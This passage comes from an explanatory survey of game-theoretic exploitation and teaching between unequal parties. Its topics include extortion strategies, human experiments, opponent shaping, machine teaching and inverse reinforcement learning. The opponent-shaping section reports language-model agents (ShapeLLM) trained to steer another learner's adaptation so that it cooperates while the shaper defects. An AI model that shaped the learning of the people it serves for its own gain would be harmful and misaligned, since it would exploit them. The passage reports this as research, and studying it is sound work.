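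However, the leader has to be confident that the simulator is accurate. Handina and colleagues also studied leaders that receive a possibly wrong prediction of the learner's payoffs. In general, no method both earns close to the Stackelberg value when the prediction is good and keeps the leader's own regret low when it is bad. When each side has only two actions, the leader can check the prediction by playing one mixture on each side of the predicted tipping point and seeing whether the learner's response changes, provided that the learner also keeps its regret low over shorter stretches. In larger games, checking a prediction can take as many rounds as finding the answer without one.

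### Computing the best plan

Finding the best plan isn't easy even with complete knowledge. Against a mean-based learner, the leader's task can be pictured as steering a point on a map. The point's position represents the differences between the totals of the learner's actions, and the region it is in determines which action the learner plays. Each of the leader's moves pushes the point in some direction. With three actions, the map is a flat surface and the plan in the first example is a path with one turn, but each further action adds a dimension.

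In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) proved that finding a nearly optimal plan against a learner using exponential weights is intractable in general. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) extended this result to a broad class of mean-based rules and to leaders that may randomize in every round. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no efficient method can always find a plan whose payoff is within a certain fixed amount per round of the best plan's.

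The proof uses games that contain a hard puzzle about networks, which is to pick as many points as possible without picking two that are connected. The leader must prepare a point before it can gain from it, but preparing two connected points provokes responses from the learner that limit the gain. A leader that could plan nearly optimally could therefore solve the puzzle.

In zero-sum games, the leader gains little by planning ahead. It can play a best response to the learner's current probabilities in every round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that this falls short of the best possible plan by at most the learner's total regret, which is small per round in a long game.

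The hardness result gives a weaker party little protection. It concerns finding nearly optimal plans in the worst cases among games with many actions. A leader can profit from a plan that is far from optimal, and the plan in the first example takes no computing power. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may also find a profitable plan by trial and error.

### What privacy is worth

Hiding one's payoffs and hiding one's learning rule have different effects. In the example with rigid and flexible learners, hidden payoffs were worth up to 0.5 per round to the flexible learner. Hidden payoffs are also valuable in repeated pricing. If a buyer is patient, plans ahead and always values the goods the same, the seller can do no better than charge the best single-round price in every round, even though each purchase reveals something about the buyer's value. A buyer whose value is above that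 price therefore keeps its information rent throughout.

Pricing seems to be unusual in this respect. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines randomly generated games in which a leader commits to a policy for the whole relationship and the follower, whose payoffs are private, plans ahead as carefully as the leader. The chance that the leader can profit from what it learns approaches 1 as the number of possible follower types grows. So even a follower with as much foresight as the leader usually can't stop the leader from profiting, and a follower that only reacts to past results is unlikely to do better.

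Hiding the learning rule matters less if the learner chooses among the standard ones, because a leader can carry out the plan from the first example knowing only that the learner is mean-based. Hiding the exact rule is mainly useful for keeping the learner's payoffs private, since it makes them harder to infer from the learner's adjustments.

A learner can also gain by making its rule public, because a public rule is a commitment. In *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025) study a learner that announces its algorithm to an opponent, who then plays the best response. The learner knows only how likely each type of opponent is. They give an efficient method for finding the no-regret algorithm that earns the learner the most. This algorithm in effect offers the opponent a menu of patterns of play, one meant for each type, and switches to a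 no-swap-regret rule if the opponent breaks the pattern. In some games, exponential weights is never the best choice, because another algorithm does at least as well against every opponent and better against some.

The method requires the learner to have a good idea of which opponents it might face. A learner without that knowledge can still safely publish a no-swap-regret rule, because the rule caps the opponent's payoff at the Stackelberg value even if the opponent fully knows the rule and the learner's payoffs.

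## Extortion, shaping and the refusal to adapt

A party can also commit itself to a rule that rewards the other party for accepting an unequal deal. In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson found simple rules of this kind in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortion strategy makes its user's gain over mutual defection a fixed multiple of the other party's gain, whatever the other party does. It needs very little computing power because each move depends only on the last round and a random draw. The stronger party's advantage here is that it can foresee how the other party will adapt, and it does not adapt itself.

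### How an extortion strategy works

With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each party gets 1 if both defect. Suppose the extortioner wants three times the other party's gain over 1. After each round it takes its own gain, subtracts three times the other party's gain, and divides the result by 13. It adds this number to 1 if it has just cooperated and to 0 if it has just defected. The sum is its chance of cooperating in the next round:

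| Last round | Extortioner's gain | Other party's gain | Extortioner's gain minus three times the other's | Extortioner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 1 − 4/13 = 9/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1 − 13/13 = 0 |
| Only the other party cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 0 + 7/13 = 7/13 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing by 13 keeps all four chances between 0 and 1. A larger number would also work and make the extortioner react more gradually.

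The rule fixes the ratio of the gains because the adjustments have to cancel out. The extortioner's rate of cooperation in rounds 1 to 1,000 is almost the same as its rate in rounds 2 to 1,001, since the two stretches share 999 rounds. So the adjustments from one round to the next must average nearly zero. The fourth column is proportional to the adjustments, so it must average nearly zero too. This means the extortioner gains three times as much as the other party, however the other party plays.

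If the other party always cooperates, the extortioner eventually cooperates in 7 of every 11 rounds on average. It averages (7 × 3 + 4 × 5) / 11 = 3.73, and the other party averages (7 × 3) / 11 = 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91.

A party that only maximizes its own payoff will give in to the extortioner. It gets 1 if it never cooperates, 1.52 if it cooperates at random in half the rounds (the extortioner then gets 2.56), and 1.91 if it cooperates in every round, which is the most it can get. A naive learner, which improves its own payoff and treats the other party as a fixed part of the environment, will therefore drift towards full cooperation and raise the extortioner's payoff at every step.

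The extortioner can choose a larger factor. Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations*, give a general formula for what happens against full cooperation. With these payoffs and a factor of χ, it becomes

extortioner's average = 1 + 10χ / (3χ + 2)

other party's average = 1 + 10 / (3χ + 2)

With a factor of 1, both parties average 3, and the strategy is tit-for-tat, which copies the other party's last move. As the factor grows, the extortioner's average approaches 4.33 and the other party's approaches 1. Gilboa and Samet's simple machine could approach the same limit against an unrestricted player, so the advantage goes to whichever party keeps its strategy fixed, even if that party is less clever.

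Two extortioners get stuck in mutual defection, with a payoff of 1 each per round, because neither ever cooperates after it. Extortion also fails against a learner that judges each action only by its payoff in that round. Defecting always gives a higher payoff in a single round, so a learner with low swap regret would defect throughout, which protects it from extortion but leaves it with 1 per round.

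### What people do

Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty biology students in Germany each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing that their opponent was a program. Each point was worth 10 cents. Sixteen students faced the extortion strategy with factor 3, and fourteen faced a milder version with factor 1.5.

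The other thirty faced generous strategies. A generous strategy compares both payoffs with the payoff for mutual cooperation, whereas an extortionate one compares them with the payoff for mutual defection. The user of a generous strategy takes the larger share of any shortfall and so never earns more than the other party in the long run. Full cooperation was the most profitable reply to all four programs.

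The students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against extortion and 68 percent against generosity. The strongly extortionate program earned 19.2 cents a round, more than its opponents' 12.8 or so. The strongly generous program earned less than its opponents, who made about 28 cents, but its own 23.7 cents was more than the extortionate program made. Taking the strong and mild versions together, the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion refused to cooperate at all, compared with one of the thirty facing generosity.

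Refusing reduced the students' earnings, but it reduced the program's more. In theory, an extortioner with factor 3 loses three units for each unit the weaker party gives up. In the experiment, when a student cooperated 10 percentage points less often against strong extortion, the student lost about 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9.

It isn't clear how far the students meant their refusal as punishment. They cooperated 81 percent of the time after the other side had cooperated and 22 percent of the time otherwise. Since an extortioner often defects, a habit of reciprocating would produce much the same refusal. But more than half the participants wrote afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. The distinction may not matter much for the weaker party, because a habit that is hard to drop can protect it as well as a principle can.

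Selfish learning does not explain the results. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, reanalyzed the data for the two strong programs. Students initially cooperated about 31 percent of the time with both. By the last three rounds, they cooperated 85 percent of the time with the generous program but only 33 percent with the extortionate one, although both programs rewarded cooperation equally well.

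### When resistance fails

People resist extortion less when they have plenty of time and know they are playing a machine. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, repeated the experiment with 256 students, using the strong versions of both strategies. They told half the students the opponent was a computer, and varied the length of the game between 60 and 500 rounds.

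When students played 500 rounds and knew their opponent was a computer, the program earned an average of 2.94 points a round with extortion and only 2.26 with generosity. Students' cooperation with the extortioner rose from 56 percent in the first 100 rounds to 76 percent in the last 100, and in the last 60 rounds the extortioner averaged 3.13, more than it could have earned from mutual cooperation. But generosity earned more when students didn't know about the computer, even over 500 rounds, and the two strategies did about equally well when students knew but played only 60 rounds. As in Mahmoodi and colleagues' experiment on influence, people seem to reciprocate less with a computer, so a machine openly identified as one may meet less resistance to an unfair arrangement than a person would.

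In these experiments, the students' partners had to keep playing with them. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) let some players replace a partner. In each of the 46 groups, one central player played a separate prisoner's dilemma against each of two partners for 60 rounds. In 29 groups there was also a spare partner, who earned nothing while waiting. Every ten rounds, the central player in these groups could replace one of the two active partners with the spare.

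The experimenters counted central players as extortioners if they cooperated at least 10 percent less than their partners while still making it pay for partners to cooperate. Only 1 of 17 met this description without the power to replace anyone, compared with 13 of 29 with it. These are the average earnings per interaction in the groups with a spare partner:

| | Central player | Partners |
|---|---|---|
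| Central player is an extortioner | 27.1 cents | 16.1 cents |
| Central player is not an extortioner | 22.1 cents | 22.1 cents |

The two rows have almost the same total, so extortion here mostly moved money from the partners to the central player and destroyed very little. In the 2014 experiment, by contrast, refusal destroyed much of the available payoff.

The difference is in how much each side loses when a partner holds out. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, that partner still gets 10 cents a round from mutual defection, but a partner sent away to wait gets nothing for at least ten rounds while the central player carries on with somebody else. Central players replaced 51 percent of partners who cooperated half the time or less, but only 17 percent of those who cooperated more. The few partners who opposed an extortioner usually lost their place, and many of them later regretted their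 early moves. Power didn't make extortion inevitable, since 16 of the 29 central players could have tried it and did not.

A third party can also make extortion profitable by rewarding the winner. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had pairs of students play each other for 49 rounds with equal power. In some pairs, one designated player could win a €10 bonus by earning at least 10 percent more than the other, and in some pairs either player could win it. Without a bonus, players cooperated in 55 percent of rounds, and some behaved much like the generous programs. With either kind of bonus, cooperation fell to 35 percent.

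Ten of the 18 designated players won the bonus. Their partners often defected in protest, but the players who behaved like extortioners did not become more cooperative over the game. The protests reduced their earnings from the game itself to less than the generous players earned. But the average player in these pairs earned only about €9 over the whole game, so a partner could not take away enough to outweigh the €10 bonus. A seller whose bonus depends on beating the customer, or a firm that wants to outdo its supplier even at a loss to itself, could be just as hard to discipline.

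The follow-up, *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021), varied what one player, here called the truster, could see of the other player's past moves. The truster does best to cooperate as long as the other player, the trustee, cooperates more than a quarter of the time. The trustee gets 4 if both cooperate, and more by defecting against a truster who cooperates. Players met a new partner in every round. Some trusters could see how often their current trustee had cooperated so far, and others could see only the trustee's last move.

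When trusters saw the whole record, 10 of 29 trustees averaged more than 4, as did 17 of 29 in a version where players submitted their strategies in advance. When trusters saw only the last move, none of the 27 trustees did in either version. In that case, a trustee who cooperates three quarters of the time looks, after each defection, the same as one who never cooperates. If trusters overlook single defections, the trustee may as well defect every time, and if they punish each one, occasional defection is no longer worthwhile. A full record lets the trustee build a reputation for being just cooperative enough. Making the stronger party's conduct visible can therefore stabilize a moderately unfair arrangement where otherwise only a fair one would have been stable, so it doesn't always help the weaker party.

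### Unbending strategies

People in the 2014 experiment refused without knowing whether the other side would ever respond. If the extortioner also adapts, the weaker party can refuse in a way that makes fairness profitable for the extortioner. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less whenever it raises its factor. They call such a strategy unbending if the extortioner also gains nothing by reacting more strongly or more gradually (the choice of 13 or a larger number above). Against an unbending strategy, the extortioner earns most by lowering its factor to 1, which means offering an even split.

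Generous strategies qualify, and the reason takes only a little algebra. Suppose the weaker party uses one that fixes its own shortfall from 3 at twice the extortioner's shortfall. The extortioner, for its part, fixes its own gain over 1 at χ times the weaker party's. Both conditions must hold at once, and only one pair of payoffs satisfies them:

extortioner's average = 1 + 2χ / (2χ − 1)

weaker party's average = 1 + 2 / (2χ − 1)

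This table compares the result with what the extortioner gets from a party that always cooperates. The extortioner's average comes first in each cell:

| Extortioner's factor | Weaker party always cooperates | Weaker party uses the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.33, 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.20, 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.05, 1.11 |

A larger factor still gives the extortioner a larger share, but the total shrinks so fast that the share is worth less.

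The table also shows how much the weaker party loses by refusing. Against a factor of 3, it gets 1.40 a round instead of 1.91 while the extortioner holds out. If the extortioner gives in, it gets 3. Without discounting, refusing is worthwhile if the extortioner gives in before about 68 percent of the relationship has passed. An impatient party, or one that needs 1.5 a round to survive, may not be able to wait that long.

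Several strategies that researchers developed for other purposes are unbending. One is PSO Gambler, a good all-round player produced by a computer search. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and never after defecting against a cooperator. It cooperates about half the time after the other party has exploited it, and about one time in eight after mutual defection. When it plays an extortioner with factor 3, PSO Gambler averages about 1.30 and the extortioner about 1.91. Both score lower than they would if the generous strategy in the table took PSO Gambler's place. A very forgiving strategy called "willing", which cooperates unless both sides have just defected, is also unbending if it makes occasional small errors.

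Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good result and changes it after a bad one. It is unbending only in harsher games, where a defector and the cooperator it exploits together earn less than two players who both defect. In the standard game, the first pair earns 5 in total and the second pair earns 2. There, win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperating after mutual defection, and an extortioner can raise its own average payoff from 2 towards 2.67 by demanding more.

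Tit-for-tat is a borderline case. It keeps the two payoffs equal, while extortion makes one player's gain a fixed multiple, greater than one, of the other's. Both can hold only if both gains are zero, so an extortioner gets 1 against tit-for-tat whether its factor is 10 or 1.1. This punishes extortion severely, but an extortioner that learns by small steps does no better by becoming slightly fairer. Against the generous strategy, every small reduction in the factor raises its payoff.

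How well an unbending strategy works also depends on the other party's starting strategy. In a companion paper, *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, Chen and Fu (2023) let the other party use any rule that reacts only to the last move it saw, not just extortion strategies. Generous strategies and closely related ones always lead such a learner to full cooperation. Some PSO Gambler-type strategies do so only if the learner is cooperative enough at the start, and otherwise it may learn to defect permanently.

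An individual's refusal can also protect others. Chen and colleagues simulated a population on a grid in which successful strategies spread to neighbouring places. When the only other players were unconditional cooperators, extortioners with very large extortion factors made up about half the population in the long run. Adding PSO Gamblers kept extortioners in the minority, however large their factor.

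All this assumes that the extortioner wants to earn as much as possible and adjusts its demands to do so. An extortioner that never adjusts will leave both sides poorer, and one that gets a bonus for winning may not mind. In the experiment with replaceable partners, an unbending partner would probably have spent much of the game waiting.

A weaker party can keep learning and still resist. McAvoy and colleagues studied a learner that tries small random changes to its strategy. It mostly keeps changes that raise the two parties' total payoff when their payoffs are close together, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart. In a simple version of the prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 2, two selfish learners ended up cooperating in only about 6 percent of simulated runs. When one of them used this rule instead, most pairs ended up cooperating,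 even though the other learner was still selfish.

The rule needs both parts, because a learner that optimizes only for the total payoff gets exploited, and one that optimizes only for equality tends to end up with equal but low payoffs. Selfish learning did better than the mixed rule when there were fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise a strategy, and the mixed rule had a clear advantage only after about 60.

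### Opponent shaping

An extortioner keeps its strategy fixed and waits for the other party to learn. A shaper chooses its actions for their effect on what the other party learns, and changes them as the learning proceeds. Machine-learning researchers call this opponent shaping. They began studying it because agents trained separately on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each treating the other as part of its environment, tend to end in mutual defection.

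The best-known early method is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), from 2018. Whereas an ordinary learner treats the other agent as fixed, a LOLA agent assumes that the other is about to take one learning step, and includes the effect of its own behaviour on that step. If x1 and x2 are the two agents' strategies, u1 and u2 their payoffs, and η the size of the other agent's step, the LOLA agent tries to increase

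u1(x1, x2 + η × ∂u2/∂x2)

Two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. But *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) lists serious limitations. A LOLA agent has to know the other agent's learning rule, it relies on derivatives that are hard to estimate accurately, and it looks only one step ahead.

In the earlier market with two firms, leading raised a firm's profit from 16 to 18. If the rival takes steps of size 0.1, a LOLA firm settles at an output of 6 / (1.5 − 0.1), or about 4.3, and earns only about 16.5. Most of the leader's advantage comes from effects that build up over many of the follower's steps, which LOLA leaves out.

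M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), from 2022, deals with this by treating many rounds of the other agent's learning as one long game. One part of the agent plays, and another adjusts the first between episodes to maximise reward over the whole series. The agent needs no formula for how the other one learns, because it learns from experience which behaviour brings the most reward in the long run. A later method, SHAPER, combined the two parts into a single neural network that keeps its memory between episodes.

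Language models don't have that kind of memory, so Garcia Segura and colleagues built a version called ShapeLLM that keeps the record in the prompt. Each training trial consists of five parallel games, each with five episodes of 20 rounds. After every episode, the ordinary learner updates to earn more in the next one. The shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to raise its total over all five episodes. The learner receives the last round's moves, while the shaper also receives a running count of every outcome since the trial began.

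Both agents are copies of the same small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. So the experiment tests unequal foresight, along with the memory that goes with it, and not unequal size. These are the average payoffs per round after training:

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
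| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator yields 4 instead of 5. No extortion strategy could average more than 3.67 against full cooperation, and a party facing an extortioner can always get at least 1 by defecting. The shaper's score of 3.96 means it defected almost all the time against a learner that almost always cooperated. Early in training, the shaper cooperated a good deal. It then cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally almost stopped cooperating.

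A learner that kept looking for better replies should have noticed that defecting gave a higher payoff. This one had probably stopped looking. A learner of this kind discovers the value of a move only by making it, so one that hardly ever defects has few chances to learn what defecting is worth. The payoffs were measured in 20-round games after training had ended, so we can't tell from them how long the learner would have stayed in this position with more training. Even so, a no-regret learner could not have averaged 0.10 over a long game, because always defecting guarantees an average of at least 1.

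Extra information alone did not produce these results. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one ordinary learner a count of the outcomes in the current episode but still trained it one episode at a time, both agents again got 1.00 in the prisoner's dilemma. The learner's initial level of cooperation also mattered little, as the shaper averaged at least 3.95 against learners that initially cooperated about 75, 50 and 25 percent of the time.

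The stag hunt came out differently because the two agents want the same thing. If both hunt the stag, they get 4 each, and if both hunt hares, they get 1 each. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets nothing and the other gets 3. Nine out of ten pairs of ordinary learners settled for hares. When one agent was a shaper, the pairs consistently learned to hunt the stag, and the learner gained exactly as much as the shaper.

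The researchers then changed the prisoner's dilemma so that the shaper got 6 for mutual cooperation, while the learner's payoffs stayed the same. The shaper now led the learner into cooperation, and the learner averaged 2.86 instead of 1.00. The same technique had earlier left the learner with 0.10. Whether a party with little foresight gains or loses from a shaper may depend mainly on the shaper's incentives.

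The experiment was limited to small models that could choose only between two moves and couldn't talk to each other. Conversation would give a shaper more ways to influence a learner, and might also give the learner more ways to notice that influence.

### When both sides can extort each other

Shaping can also lead two self-interested agents to cooperate, if each can shape the other. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report such a result from Google in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are small neural networks that can adapt in two ways. Training slowly changes a network's weights over many games. A trained network can also adapt within a single game by responding to the moves so far, while its weights stay the same. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it too.

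The researchers used a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1 point and mutual defection gives 0. They broke the process into steps.

They first trained an agent against a wide variety of fixed strategies drawn at random. Because the agent couldn't know in advance which one it would face, it learned to work out the opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting its skill at finding best replies. It made its own cooperation conditional, which got the frozen agent to adapt within the game towards cooperating on unfair terms.

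In the final experiment, two agents that had both learned to extort trained against each other. Within each game, each agent's pressure led the other to cooperate more. Training then reinforced the change, and the two moved towards mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson's extortioners end in mutual defection because neither adapts to the other. These agents still adapted during the game, so each could give in to the other's demands, and concessions on both sides left little unfairness.

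Agents also learned to cooperate without these separate steps when they played half their games against each other and half against random fixed strategies. The variety of opponents kept them adaptable and therefore open to pressure. Agents ended up defecting in two control experiments, one where they trained only against each other and one where they knew from the start whom they were facing. In neither case did they need to work out the opponent's strategy during the game, so the opponent had no adaptation to shape.

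The last step is not fully reliable. With one of the two training methods, pairs of extortioners first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random starting conditions. The agents also did not cooperate with everyone. Partway through training, they mostly defected once they had recognized an opponent whose fixed strategy did not reciprocate as tit-for-tat does.

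If only one side can shape the other, this process stops at the second step. The weaker party adapts, the stronger party learns to exploit that, and nothing pushes the stronger party to offer fairer terms. Training the stronger party for longer would, if anything, make it better at extortion, as it did for the shaper in ShapeLLM. The Google agents cooperated because each could hurt the other by shaping it, so their result gives little reason to expect cooperation when one party is much less capable than the other.

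The weaker party may be able to supply some of that pressure without any foresight, by using a fixed strategy that rewards fairness, as long as the stronger party adjusts its behaviour to what benefits it. The control experiments also suggest that the weaker party may benefit if the stronger one can't tell at first whom it is dealing with. If the stronger party sometimes meets its equals, it then has a reason to open with terms that an equal would accept. Weis and colleagues did not test this with agents of unequal ability, and a capable agent might need only a few rounds to tell the difference.

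## Teaching when teacher and student both learn

In the stag hunt, the learner gained as much as the agent that shaped it, because both wanted the same outcome. Teachers and students usually share a goal too, though they differ in what they know. Both have to adapt, because a teacher who wants the student to succeed must fit the lessons to what the student can absorb, adjusting them in response to the student's errors and questions.

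### Advice on a limited budget

Reinforcement learners improve by trial and error, and an experienced agent can spare them some of the errors by suggesting moves. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, had an agent that had mastered Pac-Man advise one that was still learning. Over hundreds of practice games, the teacher could suggest only 1,000 moves, about half as many as one well-played game takes. Human students would have limited patience, and too much advice from a very different teacher might hinder learning. Torrey and Taylor compared four ways of spending the budget:

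- Early advising uses it all on the student's first moves.
- Importance advising saves it for positions where the teacher thinks the best move is worth much more than the worst.
- Mistake correcting has the student announce each move, and the teacher steps in only if the move is wrong and the position important.
- Predictive advising does the same without announcements, so the teacher has to guess what the student is about to do.

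Mistake correcting worked best, and predictive advising sometimes matched it. A predictive teacher also learns, updating its model of the student after every game based on the student's moves. Its predictions were 79 to 86 percent accurate when both agents used the same description of the game. When the teacher used a better description than the student, its accuracy fell to 61 percent, and it would have done slightly better not to predict at all. When the student used the better description, the less capable teacher predicted the more capable student's moves with 86 percent accuracy.

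Less capable teachers also helped more capable students learn faster if their advice targeted the students' mistakes. On their own, these teachers reach about 2,600 points, while the students, which have the better description, reach about 3,800. The teachers did best when they gave their advice quickly, before the students overtook them. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that a teacher's average score matters, but so does how much its results vary relative to that average.

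### Learning when to teach and when to ask

In these methods the teacher is an expert who always recommends its own best move. Omidshafiei, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, dropped both assumptions. Two agents learn a joint task from scratch, and either can advise the other at any time. In their method, called LeCTR, each step works like this:

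1. An agent picks an action, then looks at its own estimates of what each action is worth and decides whether to ask for advice.
2. If it asks, its partner sees the student's situation and estimates, compares them with its own estimates for that situation, and either suggests an action or declines.
3. The student carries out the suggestion and learns from the result as it would from any other experience.

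Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn the task from scratch each time, using their current habits of asking for and giving advice. In the second, training adjusts those habits to help the student learn more.

The choice of reward for the teacher was critical. When teachers earned the same reward as in the task, they always told the student the best action. The pair then did well while the advice continued but badly without it, because the students had hardly explored for themselves. Rewarding teachers for the actual improvement in the pair's performance gave worse results than no teaching in two of the three games, because this measure was so noisy. The most successful reward was binary, based on whether the student's own estimate of its future reward had passed a threshold.

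These are the final scores after the advice had stopped. In the last two games the agents have to reach opposite goals:

| | No teaching | Best earlier method | LeCTR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated coordination game | 2.75 | 2.49 | 4.52 |
| Hallway | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Room | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The earlier methods had trouble because a teacher that recommends what it would do itself can't easily help a partner who needs to do something different. LeCTR's teachers sometimes suggested moves that were useful only for what the student would learn from them.

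### Language models as teachers and students

More recent work trains language models in a similar way, on maths and science problems instead of small grid games. In *Residual Advantage* (Chen and Pang, 2026), a student model tries maths problems and is told only whether its final answer is right. A larger teacher model helps to divide the credit among the steps. At each word, the method measures how much the teacher prefers the student's choice to the other words the student could have chosen. If the student gives a word probability p, the average adjustment is proportional to p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so the teacher has most influence where the student is undecided.

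In an extended version, the teacher also trains on the student's attempts and learns which ones led to correct answers. With the smaller student and one of the two training methods, average accuracy was 25.7 percent without a teacher, 29.3 percent with a fixed teacher and 30.7 percent with one that adapted. Across every combination of student and method, adaptation added between 1.0 and 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from having a teacher at all. Adaptation did not consistently increase the share of problems that the student solved at least once in eight tries.

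In *Be My Tutor* (Byeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models tutor each other, each the better of the two in a different science. The tutor comments on the other model's answers without revealing the solution, and the tutee learns to answer as it would if it could see the comments. Then they swap roles. In one pair, the materials science specialist improved from 65.1 to 70.5 percent in its own subject and from 48.1 to 55.3 percent in physics. The physics specialist improved from 51.6 to 54.3 percent in physics and from 56.0 to 66.1 percent in materials science, but it did almost as well by practising alone with a standard method (53.9 and 66.0 percent), so the materials science specialist got most of the benefit of the tutoring.

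Comments from tutors that were too far behind turned correct answers into wrong ones 2.4 times as often as comments from qualified tutors. Byeon and colleagues therefore add up how far a model falls short of the better one in each subject, and bar it from tutoring for that round if the total exceeds 20 percent. A model that was 30 percent behind in both subjects would have a total of 60 percent, so it would only receive lessons. The rule protects the tutee, but it also limits mutual teaching to models of fairly similar ability.

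Two other methods make the teacher respond to its student. *Sherpa* (2026) describes a teacher model that is rewarded for its student's improvement on a test. The teacher practises on several types of simulated student without knowing which type it has, so it must work out what the student needs from the student's replies. In *TeachBack* (2026), one model plays both roles, and each training step updates both. Only the teacher sees the end of a worked solution. The students in all these experiments are models. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that simulated partners can help to find failures but can't replace evidence about how people learn, whom they trust and how much autonomy they keep.

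### When the less capable party holds the goal

A teacher may also know the goal of a task rather than how to do it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a human and a robot who receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences. Only the human knows these preferences, so the robot has to learn them from the human, even though it may be better at everything else.

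Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers what people want by assuming that they do whatever best serves their immediate purposes. In the cooperative version, the human can also choose actions to teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the difference with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

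Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples, and the robot expects the human to make whatever is worth most at that moment:

| Human makes | Worth | Robot infers | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | θ is below 0.5, on average 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | θ is 0.5 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |

The human gives up 0.02 now by making one of each and gains 4.1 later. For any θ, making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ). The human should therefore make one of each when θ is between 41/92 (about 0.446) and, by symmetry, about 0.554. If the robot knows that the human reasons this way, its best replies stay the same, so neither gains by changing strategy.

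Averaged over all preferences, the total rises only from 69.00 to 69.27, because most people in the example have a clear favourite. Knowing θ exactly would add less than 0.01 to that, so three possible demonstrations are enough to convey nearly everything the robot needs.

The robot makes nearly everything in this example, and it makes what the human wants because the model assumes that the robot's payoff is the human's reward, not because the human bargained for it. The model therefore explains how a less capable party can pass on a goal, but not how to ensure that a more capable one will adopt it.

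The student's expectations also limit what the teacher can convey. In simulations with a robot on a grid, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared an expert, who went straight to the best spot and stayed there, with an instructor who visited several good areas. The robot made better decisions after the instructor's demonstration. But a robot that expects flawless behaviour can't tell apart the many goals that would lead to the same route, and one that expects random behaviour learns nothing. Teaching worked best when the robot expected something in between. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) reports that learning algorithms also benefit when real people deliberately demonstrate a task rather than just do it.

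The same reasoning applies when the robot is the teacher. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that wants a person to understand how much it dislikes mud. After one demonstration, the person knows that the robot dislikes mud but not how much, and would probably expect it to make a long detour. So the robot next demonstrates a case where it goes straight through the mud.

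Planning demonstrations like this takes effort. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that to teach a robot optimally, people must think about how the robot learns as well as about the task, and that they may find it easier to do the task well. The robot can take over part of this work by interpreting people more intelligently. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017), a simulated human wants to cook soup while the robot thinks the plan is salad. The human waits instead of adding spinach. If the robot interprets actions literally, it assumes that the human is acting as if the robot already knew the recipe, and it learns too little from the pause. If the robot expects the human to be informative, it reasons from the same pause that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, and it switches to soup.
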